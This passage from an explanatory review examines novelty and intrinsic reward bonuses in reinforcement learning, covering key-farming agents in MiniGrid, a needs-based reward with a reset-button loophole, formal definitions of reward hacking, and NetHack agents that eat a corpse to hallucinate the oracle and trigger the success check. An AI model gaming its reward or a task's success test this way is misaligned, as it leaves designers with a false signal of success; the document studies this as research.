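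8. Set β to zero in a copy of the trained agent and continue training. If the repeated events disappear while the task return holds or rises, the bonus was probably sustaining them.

The comparison groups matter because agents that fail the task also handle objects often. A random policy chooses each of the seven actions about 91 times in a 640-step episode. In one setting where PPO never learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, the agents still made a median of 5.69 pick-ups per episode. Metoyer's rule classed more than five repeats per episode as farming, so it mislabelled agents that had not learned the task.

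Dividing by the number of steps removes the effect of long episodes but creates a new problem, which becomes clear when Metoyer's figures are compared with those for an efficient solver that picks up the key once and finishes in 20 steps.

| Agent | Pick-ups per episode | Pick-ups per 100 steps | Repeated pick-ups per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient solver, 20 steps | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Failed agent without a bonus, about 640 steps | 5.69 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
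| Agent farming a fixed bonus, 640 steps | 297 | 46 | 46 |

The failed agent picks up the key almost six times as often per episode as the solver, but its episodes are about 32 times as long. The solver picks up the key more often per 100 steps, which makes it look worse than the failed agent. The last column adjusts for episode length and excludes the one pick-up that the task requires, so the solver and the failed agent are both close to zero, far below the farming agent.

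If agents with the bonus repeat an event much more often than both comparison groups and also take longer or succeed less, the bonus is probably doing harm. If they repeat it more often but perform as well or better, the exploration is irrelevant but does little harm. If they repeat it about as often as task-only agents that failed, they probably haven't learned the task, and lowering β could make that worse.

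A planted distractor gives a more controlled test. In two MiniGrid tasks modified by Joseph and colleagues, the "drop" action has no effect on the task but randomly recolours the floor in the agent's view. A practitioner could train agents with and without a bonus, each with the colour changes on and off, and count the drops in all four groups. The comparison includes agents without a bonus because the colour changes may also confuse them and lead to more drops. If the colour changes add 30 drops per episode with the bonus and 5 without it, the bonus accounts for about 25 of the extra drops.

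## Does the reward ask for the distraction, or does learning go wrong?

Counting events can show that an agent handles the key far too often, but not why. Endless handling may earn the highest combined reward. If so, a better learner would handle the key even more, and the designer has to change the reward. Or finishing the task may earn more, and the agent has failed to learn this. In that case, a correction that only preserves the optimal behavior may achieve nothing, because finishing was already optimal.

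Telling these two cases apart requires working out the most reward each behaviour could earn. Metoyer did this for DoorKey in November 2026, using an intrinsic reward with a known maximum. That study mainly rewards the agent for relieving simulated needs, a little like hunger, and includes an episodic novelty bonus only as a comparison.

### A reward that can never pay more than 0.75

The agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step. A view that is new in this episode lowers the "explore" need by 0.1. Picking up an object empties the "grasp" need, and changing the state of a door, including closing it, empties the "open" need. The drive D is the sum of the three squares,

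D = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

which is 0.75 at the start. The reward for a step is D before the step minus D after it, so the agent gains when it relieves a need and loses while the needs grow.

The rewards over an episode sum to D at the start minus D at the end, because the terms in between cancel. Since D is never negative, the total cannot exceed 0.75 whatever the agent does, and Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. The reward is very nearly potential-based shaping with −D as the potential. The exact form would be D before the step minus γ times D after it, with the potential set to zero when the episode ends.

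Repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up therefore gains nothing overall. Suppose g is 1/30 and the grasp need is zero. While the agent drops the key, the need grows to 1/30, which reduces the total reward by (1/30)², or about 0.0011. Picking the key up again adds the same amount back.

An episode that never reaches the goal earns no task reward, so its total is at most 0.75. To measure the return from solving the task, Metoyer found the shortest solution for 200 layouts and replayed each one with the needs running. For growth rates up to 1/30, the shortest path earned a discounted return of at least 0.989 on every layout, including the task reward. At 1/20, the needs grow so fast that the shortest path earned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Dropping and picking up the key once, at the best moment, raised the return on the worst layout to 0.966.

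On all 200 layouts, at every growth rate used in training, some route to the goal earns more reward than an agent could get without finishing. A good route under this reward can include one seemingly pointless key drop, but it never involves staying in the room until time runs out. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole room.

### The agents farmed anyway

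PPO agents nevertheless farmed the key, and more of them did so when the needs grew faster.

| Need growth per step | Runs that ended up farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two batches |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

Metoyer replayed the farming agents from the last row. Every recorded episode lasted the full 640 steps, and between 48% and 63% of the actions were attempts to pick something up or drop it. The agents kept the grasp need low while the other two needs stayed almost full. They scored badly on the reward used to train them. Their average return on the 200 layouts was −0.936, and the best of their 1,749 unsolved episodes returned −0.535.

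The fixed event bonus has no ceiling. All 20 runs with this bonus also farmed it, and they collected about 77 in bonuses per episode in a task whose own reward is always below 1. These agents had learned their reward well. Both kinds of agent drop the key and pick it up again until time runs out, but this behavior is optimal only under the fixed bonus.

Distraction by a novelty bonus can be the optimal behavior under the reward or a failure of learning. With the comparison bonus of 1/√N and β = 0.001, even a new view at every step would earn less than a quick finish, so optimal behavior cannot explain why 3 of the 20 novelty agents failed DoorKey. In the procrastination experiments with PBIM and GRM, however, waiting earned more reward at the larger coefficients, and the agents with the plain bonus waited.

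### Switching off one step of the algorithm stopped the unprofitable farming

The step is advantage normalisation, in which PPO rescales the advantages in every batch to the same spread. At a growth rate of 1/40, Metoyer tried three sizes of need reward. With normalisation, 27 of 60 runs farmed. Without it, none did, and all 60 solved the task. In a repeat with new runs, 9 of 20 farmed with normalisation and 0 of 20 without it.

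The 20 agents that farmed the fixed event bonus did so with normalisation switched off. So switching it off removed farming where farming lost reward, but not where it gained reward. This is good evidence that the two cases have different causes.

This is still a poor reason to turn normalisation off in general, because PPO trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it.

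Why normalisation leads to farming is still unclear, and Metoyer's attempts to predict farming mostly failed. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which were wrong. One of the wrong hypotheses was a formula that combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward into an index of temptation. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have cut the number of farmers to at most 2 in 10, but 7 in 10 farmed, as before. At a growth rate of 1/80, raising the reward until the index matched that of a setting with 7 farmers in 10 produced no farmers.

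Another failed hypothesis, which matters more for novelty bonuses, was that agents get stuck farming because they learn it before they first reach the goal, when the bonus is the only reward in the data. If so, starting some early episodes in the room with the goal should have reduced farming. But 10 of 20 runs farmed with this head start, compared with 9 of 20 without it, so the experiment doesn't support this explanation.

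Farming also did not carry over to an easier version of KeyCorridor, where the early repeated pick-ups faded and all 80 runs solved the task.

The rule of more than five repeats per episode also mislabelled some control groups. It counted all 10 runs of one group as farmers, although that group was rewarded for each event only once per episode and replays showed its agents dragging out the episode. It later flagged agents that got no reward for pick-ups. The high counts in the table above are more trustworthy because the replays at 1/20 show agents constantly trying to handle the key.

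### A free button that empties the needs

Metoyer then gave the agents a shortcut by making MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks, set all three needs to zero. An agent that takes this action at the start of an episode earns the whole 0.75 at once.

This does not change the argument about the optimum. The ceiling still holds because a need can have a level of zero, and an agent can press the button and then solve the task. On the 200 layouts, a route with one or two presses that finished the task always earned at least 1.462, about twice what any agent could earn without finishing. But PPO hardly ever learned such a route.

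| Task | Need growth | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor (easier version) | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On DoorKey that makes 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it.

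These agents' choices were close to random overall. Late in training, they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19% to 27% at the faster one, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among seven actions. They picked up the key in most episodes and opened the door in about one in six. They still collected 93% to 96% of the maximum possible reward from the needs.

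Most of the runs that failed had reached the goal by chance but never learned from it. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that went on to fail, only 7 had made real progress on the task before getting worse.

Metoyer offers an explanation but stresses that it is untested. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs near zero without any skill. The agent can then learn little from the need reward except when to press. Each press also gives an immediate reward, while the agent rarely reaches the goal, so in a normalised batch the small, frequent rewards set the scale PPO uses to value a success.

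The formula for D suggests a further reason. An agent that picks up the key at the start of an episode receives about 0.25 for relieving a half-full need. If it picks up the key ten steps after a press, with growth at 1/160, it receives about 0.004. Pressing the button therefore removes nearly all the reward that would have led the agent from the key to the door. That alone could reduce learning to the level of an agent without any intrinsic reward, but with normalisation on, the agents did even worse. Agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with the need reward and the button.

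### Charging for each press

A small price per press rescued the task. These runs used DoorKey with growth at 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Average success over training | Steps spent pressing, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.04 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.60 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | 0.90 | – |

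Metoyer calculated that an optimal agent on a small, simplified grid stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. The study had predicted that PPO would keep pressing at higher penalties, with about 3 of 20 runs solving the task at a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 solved it.

The result is consistent with agents pressing when it increases their total reward and stopping when it doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the higher penalty gives PPO a strong, constant learning signal from the first episode. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that acts at random loses around 9 per episode, far more than the 0.75 available from the needs. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses about 0.9, only slightly more than the needs provide. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and it included no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1.

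Under either reading, changing the reward fixed a failure that the original reward's optimal policy had not caused. A designer who finds that the optimal policy is fine still has good reason to adjust the reward, because the reward also affects how easy that policy is to learn.

### Judging a reward by the agent it produces

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, propose judging a reward function by how well an agent does when it learns from it. The designer chooses a learning algorithm, a range of environments and a measure of success, called fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over the agent's lifetime. It need not resemble the fitness measure, because a limited learner may achieve higher fitness with a different reward.

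Singh and colleagues' main example is a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by 1 for every step the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it. But the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for being fed worked very badly. The best reward function also penalised thirst, by 0.04 per step while the agent was hungry.

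The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still gave low fitness, because the reward for being free of thirst was too large. Avoiding thirst, a useful subgoal, had become a distraction, much like picking up a key when every pick-up is rewarded.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and that rewards differ only in how directly they relate to success. If they are right, whether the fault lies in the reward or in the learning matters less than it seems, since a reward that reliably makes learning go wrong is a bad reward even if the policy that maximizes it would do the task perfectly.

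### A search found useful rewards and missed the loophole

Metoyer's second study applied this idea by searching for a good reward. Each candidate reward had a need for each of four events: a new view, a pick-up, a drop and a toggle. Each need had a weight, a relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers defined a candidate. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other chose 120 using CMA-ES, an algorithm that moves its guesses towards candidates that have done well. In both searches, candidates were scored by how soon and how often PPO agents succeeded on DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, where the agent has to fetch a box from behind a locked door.

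The winner of the CMA-ES search rewards the first pick-up, the first drop and the first toggle of each episode. Those three needs never refill, so repeating one of these events gives no further reward. By the formula, the first drop gives a reward of 0.24, more than any other event. DoorKey can be solved without a drop, but UnlockPickup requires one because the agent can carry only one object and has to put down the key before it can take the box. Among all 240 candidates, those whose pick-up and toggle needs never refilled did better on average. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the farming results.

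Metoyer then trained new agents on both tasks and on a harder version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used, with 20 runs for each reward.

| Added reward | DoorKey, solved | UnlockPickup, solved | KeyCorridor (new task), solved | KeyCorridor, average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Episodic novelty, β = 0.001 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Winner of the random search | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |
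| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| The first study's need reward | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.77 |

The CMA-ES winner transferred better than novelty and the random-search winner, though the evidence comes from a single new task. The need reward from the first study did best on that task, but its designer had chosen which objects mattered. Apart from new views, it responded on KeyCorridor only to picking up a key and to opening the door that was locked at the start. Its needs also refilled, so it could reward the same event more than once. Metoyer suspects that the searched reward gives its single toggle bonus for the first door the agent happens to open, leaving none for the locked one. On UnlockPickup, where the need reward counted any pick-up and any door change, agents trained with it solved the task in only one run.

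Finally, Metoyer retrained agents on the CMA-ES winner with a button that reset the needs. The agents solved DoorKey in 4 of 20 runs, down from 20 of 20. Average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 reached without any intrinsic reward.

Here too, the behavior that earns the most reward seems to include solving the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.64, while one that presses the button and then solves the task in 20 steps earns about 1.6 without discounting. The button did not exist during the search, so the search could not select for rewards that still work when it is present. Metoyer recommends that the environments used for selection include the loopholes a designer can foresee, but this does not address unforeseen ones.

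### Three safe conversions lost to plain RND

All the evidence so far comes from small grids, and most of it from a reward based on needs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely scores without one. They compared plain RND with PBIM, GRM and PIES, the methods that protect the task's optimal policies. None of the three did better than plain RND, and they failed in different ways.

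PBIM never scored a single point, with or without normalisation. The cause was its repayment at the end of the episode, which grows to make good the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus repaid after 1,000 steps has grown about 23,000-fold. In the long episodes of this game the final reward exploded, and the agent's action probabilities got stuck at extreme values. (There was only one run of each kind, but with a failure this mechanical, more runs would probably have looked the same.)

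GRM avoids most of this by offsetting the bonus sooner. It did score, but both its normalised and plain forms scored significantly less than RND. Each form had ten runs, and RND had twenty.

PIES shrinks the bonus to zero, in this case by the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues observe that performance got worse just as the method's guarantee began to hold, so an agent could not have the benefit of the bonus and the protection of the optimum at the same time.

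### ADOPS trims only the bonuses that would change a decision

PBIM and GRM preserve the optimal policy by making the total bonus independent of what the agent does next. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour some actions over others as long as it never makes a worse action more rewarding overall than a better one. Their own method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), allows such bonuses.

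The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and for the bonus. Let V_E be the task value of the current state and Q_E the task value of taking a particular action there. V_I is the bonus the agent expects to collect from this state, F is the bonus for the action itself, and Q_I′ is the bonus value of the next step. ADOPS adds a correction to F:

- if Q_E < V_E, it adds min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γQ_I′ − F − ε)
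- if Q_E ≥ V_E, it adds max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γQ_I′ − F)

where ε is a tiny positive number. The first line deals with actions that are worse than usual for the task. If the bonus would make such an action look better than usual overall, ADOPS cuts the bonus until it no longer does. The second line raises the bonus for actions that serve the task at least as well as usual but would look worse because they are less novel.

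Suppose an agent stands in front of the open door with the key in hand, and this state has a task value of 0.90 and a bonus value of 0.10, for a total of 1.00. Dropping the key would lower the task value to 0.88, give a bonus of 0.05 and leave 0.10 in discounted later bonuses, for a total of 1.03. ADOPS cuts the bonus for the drop by slightly more than 0.03, which brings the total just under 1.00. If the drop had given a bonus of only 0.01, the total would have been 0.99 and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

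The ideal version of the method uses the values of optimal policies, which are unknown during training. The practical version uses the agent's current estimates, and Forbes and colleagues prove that it also preserves the optimal policies. But before an agent has found any task reward, the difference between its estimates of Q_E and V_E is mostly noise, so the correction would raise and cut bonuses more or less arbitrarily. A variant called ADOPES therefore phases the correction in as the estimates improve. Forbes and colleagues also tried ADOPES with half the original bonus, because the good early scores under PIES suggested that the usual coefficient was too high.

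All three versions scored higher on average than plain RND over 20 runs each, but the paper reports a significant difference only for ADOPES with the full bonus (p = 0.038). Given the number of comparisons, this is modest evidence of an improvement over RND. There is much stronger evidence of an improvement over PIES, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions. All three also beat GRM and PBIM.

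### Where this leaves the four views

The fixed event bonus is a clear example of the problem that advocates of policy-invariant bonuses describe, and a reward like that needs correcting. But preserving the optimal policy doesn't ensure that agents will learn it. Metoyer's need reward was already close to potential-based and its optimum was sound, yet agents farmed it or failed to learn. On Montezuma's Revenge, three methods that guarantee policy invariance did no better than a bonus without that guarantee. ADOPS did better than those three, which suggests that the guarantee is worth having if it leaves enough of the bonus intact to guide learning.

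The case for better measures of novelty has mixed support. The need reward did best on KeyCorridor when its designer specified which events mattered, as this view would predict. But a comparison in Metoyer's first study shows that how novelty is rewarded can matter as much as what counts as novel. One group of agents received the explore need alone, and another received the episodic novelty bonus. Both rewards respond to views of the room, and Metoyer scaled them so that a random agent would receive the same amount from each. The novelty agents solved DoorKey in 17 of 20 runs. The explore-need agents solved it in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast.

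The PIES results suggest that fading the bonus on a fixed schedule is risky in a game where the agent still depends on it. They are weaker evidence about training a separate task policy, which none of these experiments included. Such a policy might have helped Metoyer's agents with the button. Many of them still reached the goal by chance in about 2% of their episodes, and a policy trained on the task reward alone could have learned from those episodes without competition from the needs. It is unclear whether 2% would be enough, since PPO on the task reward alone failed in 9 of 20 runs.

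Nobody has run a comparable test of rewards for information. Part of their appeal is that they run out, because an agent can't gain more information than it lacked at the start. This argument has the same form as the one for the ceiling of 0.75, with uncertainty in place of need, and that ceiling did not stop PPO from going wrong. A useful test would let an agent clear the memory that its novelty or information bonus depends on. Metoyer notes that the study did not run the novelty version.

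## Is it reward hacking, and does it happen in language models?

Metoyer's agents farmed the key under both the fixed event bonus, which rewarded farming, and the need reward, which did not. An agent hacks a reward only if it scores highly on it, so only the agents with the fixed bonus could be reward hacking. Whether they were depends on which reward we treat as the proxy and what we compare it with.

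### A formal definition, applied to a door

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J_true(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) the proxy reward it earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

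If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Take two policies in the DoorKey example. One solves the task in 20 steps and reaches a new state at each of them. The other opens and closes the door until the 640 steps run out (ignoring the few steps it needs to fetch the key). With an episodic bonus of 1/√N, they earn:

| Reward | Solving | Toggling the door | Hackable on this pair? |
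|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.972 | 0 | – |
| Bonus alone | 20 | 68.7 | Yes |
| Combined reward, β = 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.069 | No |
| Combined reward, β = 0.05 | 1.97 | 3.44 | Yes |

So the bonus alone is hackable, and the combined reward is hackable on this pair once β exceeds the break-even of about 0.020.

Considering more policies can change whether the combined reward counts as hackable. With β still at 0.001, a half-trained agent that solves the room in half its episodes and stands still in the others averages about 0.52 in combined reward and 0.49 in task reward. An agent that finds a new state at every step and never finishes gets a combined reward of 0.64 and a task reward of 0. The combined reward is therefore hackable even at this small β, although the policy that maximises it solves the task quickly. A break-even coefficient compares only finishing efficiently with not finishing,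 so it doesn't account for the risk that an agent partway through training will raise its combined reward by getting worse at the task.

Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of conflict is very hard to avoid. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, each multiplied by how often the policy is expected to visit that pair. The true reward and the proxy assign different values to the same visits, so some change in the visits will usually raise one return and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that, on a large enough set of policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Other unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies, except in a degenerate case, but a neural network can adjust its action probabilities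 continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite set.

The theorem assumes a fixed reward for each state and action. A count bonus shrinks with repeated visits, so the theorem covers it only if we treat the visit counts as part of the state. The definition compares only total rewards, so it applies either way. Potential-based shaping meets this strict standard because it preserves the ranking of all policies. ADOPS provides a weaker guarantee, that the optimal policies stay optimal.

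*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

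Whether toggling a door forever in DoorKey counts as reward hacking then depends on the base policy. Toggling is hardly worse than a random policy, which earns almost no task reward, because task reward can't fall below zero. It is clearly worse than a policy that has learned the task. It is also doubtful whether novelty correlates with task reward under a random policy, since that policy hardly ever reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the bonus was never a proxy in this sense.

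### Which behaviour deserves the name

A novelty bonus can be hackable and still be useful if the agent ends up with a good policy. Nobody who adds one to DoorKey wants novelty for its own sake, and many designers let the bonus fade or switch it off for testing. So although it is easy to show that an agent can hack the bonus considered alone, that result is of little use to a designer.

The combined reward is the better candidate for the proxy because the agent trains on it and the designer expects a high total to go with success. If we treat it as the proxy, we can distinguish between cases in the earlier experiments that look alike on video.

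| Behaviour | Does it raise the combined reward? | Does it cost task reward? | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless pick-ups for a fixed event bonus | Yes | Yes, all of it | Yes |
| Waiting a few steps on each tile when β is large | Yes | Slightly, through discounting | Yes, but mild |
| Endless pick-ups under the need reward | No | Yes, all of it | No, the agent failed to learn |
| Moving keys early in training, then solving the task | For a while | Not by the end | Not in the final policy |

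Metoyer's agents with the free reset button fall in between, because they collected nearly all of the need reward but only about half the combined reward an agent could get by also finishing.

The table leaves out agents whose reward totals nobody has published, such as the ICM agents whose scores collapsed in Enduro.

### Goodhart's law and more capable agents

Reward hacking is often presented as a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Novelty can likewise become a worse measure of progress once agents are rewarded for it. Among people playing Crafter, who were not rewarded for variety, variety was associated with progress, but Pong agents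 trained on curiosity alone prolonged their rallies without scoring more.

If the law holds, better optimisers should do more damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four environments with deliberately misspecified rewards. They varied the size of the model, how finely the agent could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, once agents passed a certain level of capability, they switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. Such shifts are hard to monitor for, because tests on weaker agents may give no warning.

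Later research has looked more closely at optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a system optimises an imperfect objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to limit that pressure as a safeguard. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Khalaf and colleagues on using an imperfect reward to steer a model's answers at the time of use. As the steering gets stronger, true performance first rises and then falls, and an algorithm can estimate where to stop.

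For novelty bonuses, the prediction depends on β. At β = 0.05, a better learner in DoorKey would more reliably delay reaching the goal. At β = 0.001, it would reach the goal sooner, so greater capability would fix the problem.

The evidence is limited and mixed. In Enduro, the ICM agents got worse with more training, which resembles Pan and colleagues' pattern, but the cause is unknown. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' MysteryPath experiments, by contrast, the E3B bonus helped a more capable agent, one with a strong memory network, far more than one with an older network. A proper test would hold the bonus fixed and vary the agent's capability, as Pan and colleagues did.

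### Agents that hallucinated the goal

One answer to the complaint that novelty ignores the task is to ask a language model what counts as progress. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this for NetHack, which shows a text message on 10% to 20% of its screens. They gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages and asked which was preferable, then trained a small network to turn these preferences into a score, r_φ. The agent received

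r_int = r_φ(message) / N(message)^κ if r_φ(message) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode, κ sets how fast repeats lose value, and ε is a threshold that removes weak scores. "The door opens." was among the messages Llama 2 liked best. Opening a door therefore earned a reward, but with the division by N, opening it again earned less.

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The researchers then combined Motif's reward with the task reward on a much harder problem, in which the agent gets 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this problem without human demonstrations. Motif's agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes.

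When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agents played, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level. They had learned a different route:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, turns up.
2. Kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then look like random characters from elsewhere in the game.
3. Stay near another monster without attacking it, and survive until it happens to look like the oracle.

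The task's code checks whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle, so it recorded a success.

The researchers call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour when an agent optimises either one alone, but to unwanted behaviour when it optimises both. The agent with only the language model's reward played a cautious, sensible game, and the agent with only the task reward never discovered the trick.

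In the oracle case, the intrinsic reward led the agent to the task reward, whereas dropping a key for a bonus leads it away. The loophole was in the task reward itself, which had always counted a hallucinated oracle as a success. The agent therefore succeeded by the task reward, and its behaviour counts as hacking only if the true reward is what the designers meant, which was for the agent to travel to the real oracle.

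This makes the "composition" part of the diagnosis less convincing. The agent with only the task reward made no real progress by either route, so its failure to hallucinate shows little about the task reward. A stronger agent might have found the same loophole from the task reward alone. If so, the intrinsic reward mattered mainly because it made the agent capable enough to reach the loophole, which would fit Pan and colleagues' findings on capability.

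Some evidence supports the other side. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning much, the new agents went down the dungeon to find the oracle. The task reward was the same, so the intrinsic reward must have influenced which route the agents learned. When the researchers changed the task so that success while hallucinating no longer counted, Motif's agents still succeeded, though less often.

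Novelty enters Motif only through the division by N. The case therefore says more about intrinsic rewards in general than about novelty bonuses.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this story among 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions, and describe the agent as seeking hallucinations "to feign success". "Feign" suggests an intention to deceive, but the experiment gives no reason to assume one, since the agent got the same reward for a real oracle as for an imagined one. They also argue that building on models trained on internet-scale data has not removed such failures and can make them worse. Motif is a modest example, because Llama 2's knowledge of the game helped the agent survive long enough to cheat.

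### Counting over a language model's reasoning

In Motif, the language model only helped to write the reward. Researchers now also add novelty bonuses when they train language models, but they have measured very few cases of a model exploiting one. The closest example is an experiment in which removing a filter on the bonus made the model perform worse than it did with no bonus.

In this kind of training, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The task reward usually comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, sets how strongly training makes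 that answer more or less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much like an agent in DoorKey before its first success.

MERCI, a method from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, adds a count bonus. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so it estimates counts with random coin flips. Each time a state occurs, the method labels it with 20 random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the labels. Since the labels are random, the best the network can do is predict their average. The average of N coin flips has an expected square of 1/N, so

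(1/20) Σ f_j² ≈ 1/N

where f_j are the network's 20 outputs. A state seen once gives about 1 and a state seen four times gives about 0.25. Because the network works on a language model's internal representation of the text, similar passages can share a count.

An answer's bonus is the square root of these 1/N values summed over selected tokens and divided by the answer's length. Zhang and colleagues explain that each 1/N stands for a variance, and variances should be added before taking the square root. A hundred steps with a variance of 1 each would count as 10, whereas adding their square roots would give 100 and exaggerate the value of long answers.

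Three filters determine which tokens keep their bonus. One keeps only the top 30% of bonuses in each answer, another drops isolated spikes, and a noise filter removes any bonus for meaningless repetition, needless code, or rare characters "generated solely to chase the bonus".

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and tested it on six benchmarks. DAPO in the table is a refinement of GRPO.

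| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 8 to 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| The same, without the noise filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| The same, without the other two filters | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

The gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary across training runs. One of the largest, from 50% to 60% on a 2025 competition, is three more problems solved out of 30. MERCI also raised accuracy in writing database queries, from 74.7% to 78.0% on an unfamiliar dataset.

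The run without the noise filter is the closest thing to a measurement of bonus farming. Its average accuracy was 1.6 points below plain GRPO's, so the unfiltered bonus did more harm than good. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model produced repetition, code or odd characters in that run.

Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers checked which text received high bonuses. These passages included new lines of reasoning and specialised terms, but also Python code and its supposed output. The model had no tool for running code in this task, so the researchers treated the code as noise. That judgement required knowledge of the task, as did removing useless actions from MiniHack.

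MERCI also caps the bonus at half the size of the advantage, so a novel wrong answer still becomes less likely, though more slowly. If all the answers to a question are wrong, their advantages are zero, and by the formula the capped bonus is zero too. This prevents a model from earning bonuses for novelty on questions it can't solve, but it also means that MERCI doesn't help before the first success, when bonuses made the biggest difference in DoorKey and Montezuma's Revenge.

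### Nonsense is novel too

In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish methods that measure novelty token by token from methods that judge whole answers. They warn that a model can raise a token-level score by writing incoherent text. For example, if the bonus for a token is its surprise, −log p, a sensible word with probability one half gets 0.7, while a random fragment with probability one in a million gets 13.8, about 20 times as much.

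This is another form of the noisy TV problem. When a model solves a maths problem on its own, nothing outside it is random, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. But the model can produce noise itself, as the agent in the maze could by changing the channel.

The survey argues this without an experiment, and notes that nobody has compared the existing methods on a shared benchmark. It also warns that every extra reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. Some researchers now base the extra reward on the model's confidence instead of novelty. One method penalises a model for being certain on hard problems and rewards certainty on easy ones.

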